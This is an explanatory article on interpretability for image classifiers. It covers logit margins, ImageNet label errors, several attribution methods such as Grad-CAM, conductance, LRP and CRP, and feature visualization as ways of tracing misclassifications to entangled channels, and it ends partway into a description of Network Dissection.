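# Tracing misclassifications in image networks to entangled intermediate features

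## How an image network reaches a class score, and what counts as an error

An image classifier scores every class on a fixed list for a given picture and outputs the class with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes ranging from dog breeds to kitchenware. They measure accuracy on its validation set, 50,000 images kept apart from the training data.

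When a network misclassifies an image, its intermediate layers hold a record of how it reached that answer. Researchers can try to trace the wrong score back through those layers to the parts of the image that produced it. This is one branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Tracing is difficult because often none of the intermediate numbers represents a single thing a person could name.

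### From a picture to a block of numbers

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge and has since become a popular network to study in this kind of work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, used it because its units seemed unusually meaningful to people, so other networks may well be harder to interpret.

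InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. A layer's output is therefore a block of numbers with three axes, two for the position in the image and one for the detector. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responded at one position. For an image of the standard size, the output of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, has 14 by 14 positions and 512 detectors, or about 100,000 activations.

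Within the block, the values from one detector form a channel (or feature map), a 14-by-14 grid that shows where in the picture that detector responded. The values from all 512 detectors at one position form an activation vector, which describes one patch of the image. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, one channel might respond strongly around the ears and hardly at all elsewhere, which would make "floppy ear" a reasonable first guess at what it detects.

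Channels respond to different features at different depths. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a Distill article, mapped activations from a million images and found mostly textures and simple patterns in the early layer mixed3b. By mixed4c, it found features like eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share. In mixed5b, the last mixed layer, the activations matched the classes much more closely. For example, sand and water were separate in mixed4c, where both counted towards "sandbar", but had fused in mixed5b.

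A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches and carries one vector, called a token, for each patch through its layers. The grid of tokens corresponds to the spatial axes, and the entries of each vector correspond to the channel axis. The match is loose because tokens exchange information across the whole image at every layer, so a token in a late layer may no longer describe its own patch.

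### From activations to a score

After mixed5b, InceptionV1 averages each channel over all positions, a step called average pooling. This turns a block of 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels into a list of 1,024 numbers, and from here on it makes no difference where in the picture a detector responded. Earlier layers also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood.

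The final linear layer has 1,024 weights for each class. It multiplies each pooled channel by the class's weight for that channel, sums the products and adds a constant to get the class's raw score, or logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

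For the study of errors, the useful quantity is the difference between two logits:

logit margin = logit of the wrong class − logit of the right class

That wrong class scores higher than the right class exactly when the margin is positive. The wrong class's probability divided by the right class's equals *e* to the power of the margin, so this ratio doesn't depend on the scores of the other 998 classes.

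In an example with invented numbers, a network classifies a picture of a person in a ski mask in front of mountains as "ski". Suppose that only two pooled channels matter, one for snow with the value 3.0 and one for knitted fabric over a face with the value 1.5. The snow channel has a weight of 1.0 for "ski" and 0.4 for "ski mask"; the fabric channel has weights of 0.2 and 1.1. Ignoring the constants, the logit is 3.3 for "ski" and 2.85 for "ski mask". The margin is 0.45, which makes "ski" about 1.6 times as probable. Snow contributed (1.0 − 0.4) × 3.0 = 1.8 to the margin and fabric contributed −1.35. Snow also raised the logit for "ski mask", the correct class, but it contributed to the error because it raised the logit for "ski" more.

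This calculation is exact for mixed5b because pooling and the final layer only multiply by fixed numbers and add. For earlier layers the relationship is not linear, so researchers use estimates of each part's contribution, called attributions.

The final layer's weights already reflect part of the pattern of errors before the network receives any image. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) treated each class's list of weights as a template and tested whether networks confuse classes with similar templates. Similarity matched confusion more closely in networks whose templates grouped classes by specific kinds rather than broad ones. Template similarity may explain why a network tends to confuse a certain pair of classes, but not why it misclassified a particular photograph.

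### Features, and how they come to be entangled

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as floppy ears. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular mixture of channels. A feature need not match a single channel. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which appeared to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings.

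Some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. A strong response alone therefore doesn't identify which of them is present, just as a driver can't tell what is wrong from a dashboard light that comes on for both low oil and an open door.

In superposition, by contrast, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Similarly, a stereo recording can place five instruments between two loudspeakers. The balance of left and right identifies an instrument playing alone, but when two play the same note, one on each side, the balance can resemble that of a silent third instrument in the middle. Such false readings are called interference. Where the distinction does not matter, "entangled feature" means any feature that nobody can read separately from others, whether because of a polysemantic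 channel or because of superposition.

A spurious correlation is a link between a property and a class that holds in the training data but isn't part of what makes an image belong to the class. For instance, oxen often stand on green pastures, so a network may learn to classify an empty pasture as "ox". This error doesn't require entanglement. The network could make it even if the pasture feature had only one meaning and its own direction.

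A network can favour the wrong class just because two classes share a feature, even if no channel has two meanings. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* found that in the layer mixed4d, windows, cranes and water all count towards "fireboat", but windows alone count more towards "streetcar" than towards "fireboat". A fireboat photographed with little water in the frame could therefore plausibly be misclassified as a streetcar.

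Explaining a mistake requires finding out which intermediate features made the margin positive and why they responded. The explanation can involve three separate claims: that a feature contributed to the error, as snow did in the calculation above; that the feature is entangled; and that the entanglement caused the error, so that the network would have answered correctly if the feature had been separate from the others. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third, because a polysemantic channel can contribute to an error while responding to exactly what its name suggests.

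### Is it an error at all?

A benchmark records an error whenever the network's top answer differs from the label. ImageNet's labels are less reliable than their long use suggests, so someone has to look at the image before tracing an error to the network's intermediate features.

The most careful study of individual mistakes is still *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). It tested a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters on about 20,000 validation images, for which experts had already listed several acceptable classes where needed. Even with any listed class counted as correct, the model made 676 apparent mistakes, and a panel of five reviewed them all. In 221 cases the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given, and the panel decided that in 140 of these the answer was right or the label was at fault. A second pass removed another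 158. Together, the two passes removed 298 apparent mistakes because the prediction was correct or unclear, or because the label was wrong or problematic, and left 378.

"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" takes its title from a photograph labeled "dough" that the model classified as a bagel. The dough was about to become one. The model classified another photograph, labeled "bee", as a fly, and the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. A classification of "taxi cab" looked baseless until the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of its taxis.

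The result does not seem limited to one model. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 198 new answers from a second, more accurate model and found that 92 were correct or involved a problematic label. The panellists were not experts on dogs or insects, and they concede that their categories are partly a matter of judgment. They also looked only at recorded mistakes, so they would have missed any image where the model agreed with a wrong label.

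For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Objects from more than one class appeared in 33.3% of the images, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a phone and several other objects from those classes. Volkov and colleagues point out that the single label typically reflects the search query that found the picture, and often misses the most prominent object. Earlier relabelling projects found more than one class in only 11% to 22% of images, so this figure depends a good deal on how small an object the annotators mark.

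Suppose a picture shows an ox in front of a barn but is labeled only "ox", and a network answers "barn". A trace would find barn features that pushed the margin up in response to an actual barn, so only the label would need explaining. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models and found that missing labels of this sort account for up to 60% of a model's recorded errors.

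The danger is greater for anyone who picks interesting cases, because stubborn errors are disproportionately label errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a single-author preprint, used the new labels to count how often the original label was wrong among the images that various classifiers miss:

| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 11.1% |
| Mistakes of AlexNet, an early and weak network | 18% |
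| Mistakes of one ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network | 28% |
| Mistakes of the most accurate of 66 classifiers | 42% |
| Images that all 66 classifiers miss | 61% |

An investigator who looks for a failure that a range of good networks share will therefore pick a mislabelled image more often than not. Guo counts a label as right whenever its class is somewhere in the image, so these figures exclude cases like the ox in front of the barn. Of the images that all 66 classifiers miss, only 11% have a correct label, show a single labelled object and received no prediction that names something actually in the image.

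This check has errors of its own, since the relabelling by Volkov's team and an older one from 2020 agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. That hardly matters for a single case, because a person can look at the picture and check whether it shows the labelled object, whether it also shows the predicted one, and whether the two classes overlap. For example, ImageNet has both an "African elephant" class and a "tusker" class for animals with tusks. If several answers are acceptable, it makes sense to measure the margin against the highest-scoring of them.

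But looking at the picture cannot establish why the network went wrong. Vasudevan's panel attributed 52 of the 378 genuine mistakes to spurious correlation. In one, the scene held a mouse, a desk and a monitor, and the model predicted "desktop computer" although no computer was visible. The panel's explanation is a sensible guess, made without examining any activations. The program of Peychev and colleagues, which looks for pairs of classes that often appear together, put only 7 of the same 52 mistakes in that category and left 23 unexplained. Part of the gap comes from a rule that assigns the mildest explanation available, but agreement this poor suggests that the label "spurious correlation" is a hypothesis to test by tracing.

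There are plenty of clear errors to use as test cases. Guo started with 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept those for which both relabellings confirm that the picture shows its labelled class and no other. That left 444 images. Another 36 models, not used in the selection, still got more than half of them wrong.

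## Attributing a wrong class score to intermediate feature maps

After confirming that an error is real, a person can trace it backward from the network's last layer, where the calculation is exact. In earlier layers, attribution methods can disagree about which channel pushed the score towards the wrong class.

### Splitting the margin at the last layer

Like the margin between "ski" and "ski mask", every logit margin at this layer is a sum with one term per pooled channel:

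margin = sum over channels of [activation × (weight for the wrong class − weight for the right class)]

There is also a leftover term, the difference between the two classes' constants, which is the same for every image.

Suppose a network with three channels and no constants classifies a photograph of a cat as "car". The numbers are invented:

| Channel | Activation | Weight for "car" minus weight for "cat" | Contribution to the margin |
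|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Cat faces and car fronts | 2.5 | 0.8 | +2.0 |
| Total | | | +0.5 |

The wheel channel has the largest weight difference but contributes nothing, because the photograph shows no wheel. The fur channel counts towards "cat", but the third channel, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, outweighs it and makes the margin positive. Without the third channel, the margin would be −1.5 and the network would classify the photograph as "cat".

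The shared channel contributed to the error, and the example defines it as entangled. Showing that the entanglement caused the error is harder, because setting the channel to zero also removes a response to the cat's face, which a network with separate detectors would have kept and probably counted towards "cat". A proper test would need that other network's weights, which this calculation doesn't include.

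The margin also splits exactly by position. Pooling averages each channel over positions, so adding up the channels' terms at one position gives that position's share of the margin. This is called class activation mapping (CAM). Each channel has the same weight at every position, and its activations are never negative because the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A channel at this layer therefore pushes the margin in the same direction wherever it responds, but this doesn't hold for earlier layers.

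A large term could reflect a bad activation or a bad weight. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to distinguish the two in a ResNet18, a fairly small network, trained on ten classes. They translated its last-layer activations into the representation of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and had CLIP classify the translation. If CLIP classified both the original image and the translation correctly, they attributed the error to the final layer. If CLIP classified the image correctly but the translation incorrectly, they attributed the error to the earlier layers. About 60% of the misclassifications were final-layer errors and 40% were earlier-layer errors. These shares depend on how good the translation is, and Hu and colleagues counted cases with both faults as earlier-layer errors.

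An entangled channel makes this division awkward because neither its response nor its weight looks faulty on its own. In the cat example, the shared channel should respond to a cat's face, since that is one of the things it detects, and its weight towards "car" is right for photographs of cars.

### Activation times gradient

An activation in an earlier layer affects the margin through all the layers that follow, so it has no fixed weight. The simplest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the margin rises when that activation rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays the same. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates contributions by multiplying the two:

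attribution = activation × (∂ margin / ∂ activation)

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. This is correct at the last layer, where the formula gives the same numbers as the exact split.

The article applies the formula to the logit of a single class. For an error, it makes more sense to subtract the right class's attribution from the wrong class's, because a channel may raise many logits at once without affecting which is highest. The result is the attribution to the margin between the two logits, since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, dealt with the same problem by subtracting each unit's average contribution across all classes.

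A middle layer of InceptionV1 has one attribution for every activation, which is too many for a person to read. Spatial attribution reduces them to a heat map by summing over all channels at each position, while channel attribution sums over all positions in each channel and produces a ranked list of channels.

Both sums can hide what matters. Suppose the cat sits in front of a radiator, and an earlier layer has only two channels and two positions. Stripes on a cat's face count towards "cat", while stripes on the radiator resemble a car's grille and count towards "car". Each cell below shows activation × gradient, again with invented numbers:

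| | Cat's face | Radiator | Channel attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.0 × −1.5 = −1.5 | 2.0 × 0.7 = +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Round shapes | 2.0 × 0.8 = +1.6 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | +1.6 |
| Spatial attribution | +0.1 | +1.4 | |

The heat map would highlight the radiator and leave the face almost blank, although round shapes on the face made the largest single contribution to the "car" score. The channel list would rank round shapes first and give stripes little weight, although stripes on the radiator contributed nearly as much. Only the full grid shows both the round shapes on the face and the stripes on the radiator as large contributions.

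*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both sums "extremely lossy". As a compromise, it uses matrix factorization to group activations that tend to occur together in one image.

The gradient also depends on what else the picture contains, so a channel's attribution in one photograph may not hold in another. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averaged attributions over many contexts and found that in early layers the averages were very small and pointed to fairly arbitrary classes. A texture alone is weak evidence for any class, so it makes sense to start a trace in the later layers.

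### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a widely used method that looks similar but can give quite different answers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a heat map showing where a network finds evidence for a class, without having to change the network's design as CAM often required. The calculation has two steps:

channel weight = average over positions of (∂ class score / ∂ activation)

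heat at a position = ReLU(sum over channels of channel weight × activation)

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole image before multiplying, whereas activation times gradient keeps a separate gradient for every position. In the radiator example, with the margin in place of the class score, the stripes channel has gradients of −1.5 at the face and 0.7 at the radiator, which average to −0.4. Its response to the radiator therefore counts against "car", although it actually supports that class. The heat is −0.4 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.2 at the face and −0.4 × 2.0 = −0.8 at the radiator, which the ReLU sets to zero. Grad-CAM therefore highlights the face and leaves the radiator blank, while spatial attribution does roughly the reverse.

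Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without it. But the ReLU also removes the evidence for the right class, which an investigator tracing an error needs to see what counted against the wrong class.

Grad-CAM's heat values do not generally add up to the class score. On the last layer of a network with average pooling, the method reduces to CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used it on the last convolutional layer, and found that in ResNets its maps distinguished classes much less well at shallower layers. LayerCAM, a later variant compared with other methods in *Playing the network backward* (2026), weights the evidence separately at each location, which avoids the problem of averaging gradients across locations.

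### Tracing one layer further back

Knowing that a channel contributed +2.0 to the margin doesn't explain why the channel responded. To find out, one can treat that channel as the output and attribute its activation to the channels in the layer before. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write this as:

attribution of earlier channel *i* to later channel *c* = sum over positions of [activation of *i* × ∂ (summed activation of *c*) / ∂ (activation of *i*)]

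If the shared channel's response to the misclassified cat came mostly from detectors for eyes and whiskers, the channel was responding to cat features, and the error began when the final layer counted that response as evidence for a car. If the response came mostly from a headlight detector that responded to the cat's eyes, the error began earlier, and the trace should continue from that detector.

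Hesse and colleagues used the formula to compare what activates a channel in different classes. Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 is important for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". For each class, they averaged the channel's attributions to earlier channels over training images, then compared the two lists of averages. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with identical proportions, was 0.47, so the two classes activate the channel largely through different earlier channels.

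The formula weights every position in the later channel equally, even though the margin may depend on the channel's response in only one corner of the image. Weighting each position by the margin's gradient there fixes this. The bigger practical problem is that each step back adds several branches, and an investigator who follows only the largest may miss smaller ones that together contribute more.

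### Where the straight line breaks

Activation times gradient misestimates a feature's contribution to the class score when the gradient at the current activation differs from the gradient at the values leading up to it. The clearest case is saturation, where the feature has already had its full effect. Increasing it further doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the method attributes nothing to the feature.

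Suppose the margin rises by 1 for each unit of a feature's activation but stops rising once the activation reaches 1. At an activation of 2, the feature has added 1 to the margin, but the gradient is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives the feature a score of 2 × 0 = 0, even though it may have caused the error. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) use a similar example in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

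The estimate can also be too high. If a feature has no effect on the margin until its activation passes 1 and then adds 1 per unit, an activation of 1.1 adds only 0.1, but the formula gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1.

Interactions between features cause a different problem. Suppose a later unit responds only when two features are present together, so that its output is max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0). When both activations are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 1, so each feature gets an attribution of 1 and the total is twice the output. Each attribution correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone, which brings the output to zero, but the two can't both be shares of the same output.

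Max pooling makes gradients noisy because the whole gradient goes to the largest activation in each neighbourhood. If the four activations in a neighbourhood are 2.0, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the first gets all of it, and a barely visible change to the image could move it all to the second. Removing the first would lower the output by only 0.1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that this left noise and checkerboard patterns in its spatial attributions for GoogLeNet. The paper instead shares the gradient among the four in proportion to their activations, which gives the first two about 47% and 44%. It also cancels out the checkerboards. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps are no longer based on the network's true gradient.

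### Adding up small steps: conductance

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by taking many small steps instead of one. It starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and gradually changes it into the photograph. At each step it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, then adds up the products.

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden units and called the result conductance, the amount of attribution that flows through a unit on its way from the pixels to the output. Their formula adds up the flow from every pixel separately, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that it simplifies. By the chain rule, the effects of all the pixel changes on a unit add up to the change in that unit's own activation, so the pixels drop out:

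conductance of a unit = sum over steps of [(∂ output / ∂ activation) × change in activation]

With infinitely small steps, the sum becomes an integral. A channel's conductance is the total over its units.

In the saturation example, the activation rises from 0 to 2 as the image fades in. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that rise and 0 for the second, so the conductance is 1, the correct gain. In the overshoot example, the conductance is 0.1, which is also correct. Conductance also satisfies completeness, meaning that the values for all the units in a layer add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline. If the output is the margin, this sum is the change in the margin from the black image to the photograph, so it excludes any preference the network has for "car" over "cat" on a black image.

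Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among features. For the unit that needs both *a* and *b*, each feature gets 0.5 if the two rise together. If *a* rises first, it has no effect until *b* follows, so *a* gets 0 and *b* gets 1. The result is reversed if *b* rises first. The division is therefore path-dependent, and for conductance the path depends on how the hidden units respond as the image brightens. A feature that already appears in a dim image may get less of a shared effect than one that needs full brightness, even though this difference in brightness has little to do with the error.

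### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose dividing each unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

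relevance passed from unit *j* to input *i* = (*z*ᵢⱼ / sum of all inputs' *z* to *j*) × relevance of *j*

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation of *i* times the weight that connects it to *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 2.0 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the method also gives a relevance for every intermediate channel.

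Bach and colleagues point out that a constant total doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. One could split the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution and still get the right total. For the cat misclassified as a car, that would split the margin of +0.5 into +0.21 for fur and +0.29 for the shared channel, as if fur had pushed the network towards "car".

The proportional rule keeps the signs but produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contributed 1.00 and −0.99, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 becomes +100 and −99. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes the plain rule as unusable in such cases. The common fix is the ε-rule, which adds a small number to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images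 using explanation methods* used this rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer of its networks. With ε = 1, the two inputs above get about +0.99 and −0.98. These values are reasonable, but they add up to only 0.01, so nearly all of the original relevance is lost rather than conserved.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, plain LRP gives the same numbers as activation times gradient. A ReLU passes a positive sum on unchanged, so an active unit's relevance divided by its summed input equals its gradient, and the proportional rule becomes the chain rule. In practice, the two methods differ because of bias terms and modified rules such as the ε-rule. Vision transformers need further rules because their tokens exchange information through multiplication. AttnLRP is one set of such rules, and *Playing the network backward* also includes it in its comparison.

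Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, is more useful for tracing an error, because it can follow one channel at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, run LRP backward as far as a chosen layer, set the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, and continue to the pixels:

relevance passed from *j* to *i* = (*z*ᵢⱼ / sum of all inputs' *z* to *j*) × relevance of *j* × (1 if *j* is in a selected channel, otherwise 0)

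The result is a heat map for the selected channels alone. As long as the rules conserve relevance, its values add up to what those channels contributed to the score. For the cat misclassified as a car, an investigator would keep the shared channel's +2.0 and see which parts of the photograph it came from. Investigators can also set conditions in several layers at once, for example to keep only the relevance that reached "car" through both an eye detector in an earlier layer and the shared channel.

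Achtibat and colleagues also add up the relevance that passes from one channel to each channel in the layer below. In VGG-16, another ImageNet network, they traced a channel that seemed to respond to an animal on a branch. For one photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the channel's relevance went mainly to lower channels for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers or threads.

Another of their examples shows that channels that respond to the same thing can have opposite effects. Four channels in a VGG-16 network all responded to the buttons on a remote control. Two that seemed to represent round buttons counted towards "remote control", one that represented keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. For a photograph of a laptop, the effects were nearly reversed. If the network confused the two classes, the activation maps alone would be little help in explaining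 why.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) selects whole channels, so it can't separate the two meanings of a channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Its heat map may still show which one the channel responded to, because the two rarely appear in the same place in an image.

### How well the estimates hold up

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises the most fundamental objection to attribution, that dividing an output among its inputs may be a mistake in principle if the output results from interactions between them. Olah and his co-authors replied that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the mapping is simple and essentially linear. For layers further apart, attribution from high-level features to the output was, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they doubted that path dependence was a dominating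 problem.

The first part of this reply is sound for a single convolution, which is linear, but the reply suggests it covers a larger step. Each named layer of InceptionV1 combines several operations, so going from mixed4c to mixed4d crosses ReLUs and max pooling, both of which can make a linear estimate inaccurate. The second part is an impression that the article doesn't support with measurements.

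Dhamdhere and colleagues ran two tests on the same network design. In the first, they took 100 ImageNet images, switched off the ten channels that a method ranked highest for each image, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted class's score fell. In the second, they used each method to choose channels for telling five classes apart, and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. They repeated this for four sets of classes. One of the competing methods, internal influence, adds up gradients along the path but leaves out the changes in activation.

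| Method | Correlation with the drop in score | Accuracy with about 5 chosen channels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% |

Among the most active channels, activation strength alone gives almost no indication of how much the score depends on a channel, so the most strongly activated feature map for a misclassified photograph is a poor place to start tracing the error.

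Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the first test unfairly favours activation times gradient, because switching off one channel is much like taking a gradient. That objection is fair if the aim is to divide up the whole score. But if the aim is to find out whether a single channel tipped the margin, the test measures almost exactly that, and activation times gradient did better on it. Conductance did better at finding channels that characterize a class, although with 20 channels the gap narrowed to 87.8% against 84.4%.

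They also switched off channels in order of conductance until the prediction changed. On average, this took 3.7 of the 5,484 channels, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. If errors behave the same way, a trace could often focus on a few channels. But high conductance does not show that a channel is entangled. One channel that mattered for "cheeseburger" also had high conductance for a photograph of a bagel, probably because the two look alike.

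In a harder test, Shrikumar and colleagues checked whether attributions predict the effect of resetting many units at once. Using a network for handwritten digits, they took the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' attributions. Completeness doesn't guarantee that these match, because it only fixes the total for the whole layer. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single step of gradient times the difference from the black image. Conductance took about 40 times as long to compute, even with only ten steps.

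DeepLIFT, an older method, gave the best result. It compares each activation with its value on a reference image and passes the differences backward by fixed rules. Its error was about 43% lower than conductance's in the second layer and 8% lower in the first. A theoretical drawback is that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Shrikumar and colleagues also warn against concluding from one small network that a single step is generally good enough, because it fails easily under saturation.

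Recent work hasn't settled on a method for attributing class scores to hidden layers. Hesse and colleagues chose activation times gradient for its simplicity and found it worked well enough. They note that LRP or integrated gradients could replace it. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applies DeepLIFT at a hidden layer, on the grounds that attribution to pixels can be unreliable.

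Much of the newest testing still concerns pixels. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* enlarges Grad-CAM's coarse map to the size of the image before evaluating it. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five pixel-level methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, on images with watermarks or altered lightness. For comparison, it included an edge detector, which ignores the network. It concludes that salience, rather than how informative a feature is for the task, drives these explanations. That is a serious warning about heat maps, but the study didn't directly test rankings of hidden channels.

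Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion from an explanation. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each method had its own group of 25 people recruited online. With CRP, participants recognized the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was present and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. Participants scored 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. The CRP group also saw example images for each channel, which may account for part of its advantage. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%.

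## Finding out what a feature map responds to, and why it can be several things

A trace identifies a channel, such as channel 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, and may include a heat map of where the channel responded. This doesn't establish what the channel detects, because one photograph shows only one of the things that activate it. Researchers look for the others by collecting photographs, generating new images or comparing the channel's responses with labels, but all of these methods can miss a second meaning. Researchers often call a channel a "unit" or a "neuron".

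### Photographs that excite the channel

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the channel most. It helps to crop each one to the region with the strongest response, since a whole photograph may contain several things that could be responsible.

Researchers usually find polysemantic units by noticing that a unit's top images fall into several distinct groups, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). The paper's example is a unit late in a version of InceptionV1 whose top images show a mix of dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats.

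The images that activate a channel most strongly may not show which feature it responds to, because things in photographs tend to appear together. If every floppy ear in the top 20 images belongs to a dog on a lawn, the channel might be responding to ears, fur or grass.

The top images can also miss a second kind of object that the channel responds to. Suppose a channel has activations between 6 and 10 for cat faces and between 3 and 5 for car fronts. If the collection contains a few hundred cats, the top 50 images will all show cats, and the channel will seem to detect only cats. But if the channel's weight for the wrong class exceeds its weight for the right class by 0.8, a car front with an activation of 4 still adds 3.2 to the margin. The misclassified photograph may well be a case like this, since we have no reason to expect it to be among the channel's strongest examples.

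*Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article, points out that a collection of photographs can also show what activates a channel moderately. Sampling from several levels of activation takes little effort and would reveal the cars.

### Generating an image that excites the channel

Feature visualization creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the channel's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who looked for

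*x*\* = the image *x* that maximizes *h*(*x*), among all images with ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation and ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. Fixing the size prevents the optimization from raising the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. In a network for handwritten digits, Erhan's method produced lines and curves for units in early layers and entire digits for units in late ones.

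With a network for photographs, this method mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* describes the results as high-frequency patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. The usual remedy is to restrict the image further. One way is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after these changes. A third is to search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. This gives the most convincing images, but it may be unclear which parts come from the channel and which from the generator.

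The main advantage over photographs is that the optimization adds only what increases the activation or what the restrictions favour. If the channel responds to ears and not to grass, the optimization should not add a lawn to the image.

A single run, however, usually ends with one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* therefore generates several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image, it calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds together:

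*G*ᵢⱼ = sum over positions of [activation of channel *i* × activation of channel *j*]

These numbers describe the image's textures and patterns but contain little information about where they appear. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' *G* values, so it is highest when the images have different patterns. The optimization maximizes the activation and the diversity term together.

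Adding a diversity term can greatly change what a unit appears to detect. For one unit in the layer mixed4a, simple optimization produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. This kind of response could contribute to a misclassification, but it could not be predicted from the first visualization.

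The diversity term has costs too. It can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

### Matching the channel to labels and captions

Network Dissection, a method by David Bau and colleagues, replaces the human eye with a measurement. Feucht and Bau describe how it works on VGG-16, here trained to classify scenes. For each channel, the method marks the regions of many images where the activation is in the channel's top 1%. A separate segmentation model, which assigns a label to each part of an image, marks where each concept appears. The method then calculates the overlap, called intersection over union (IoU):

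IoU = area in both sets of regions / area in at least one of them

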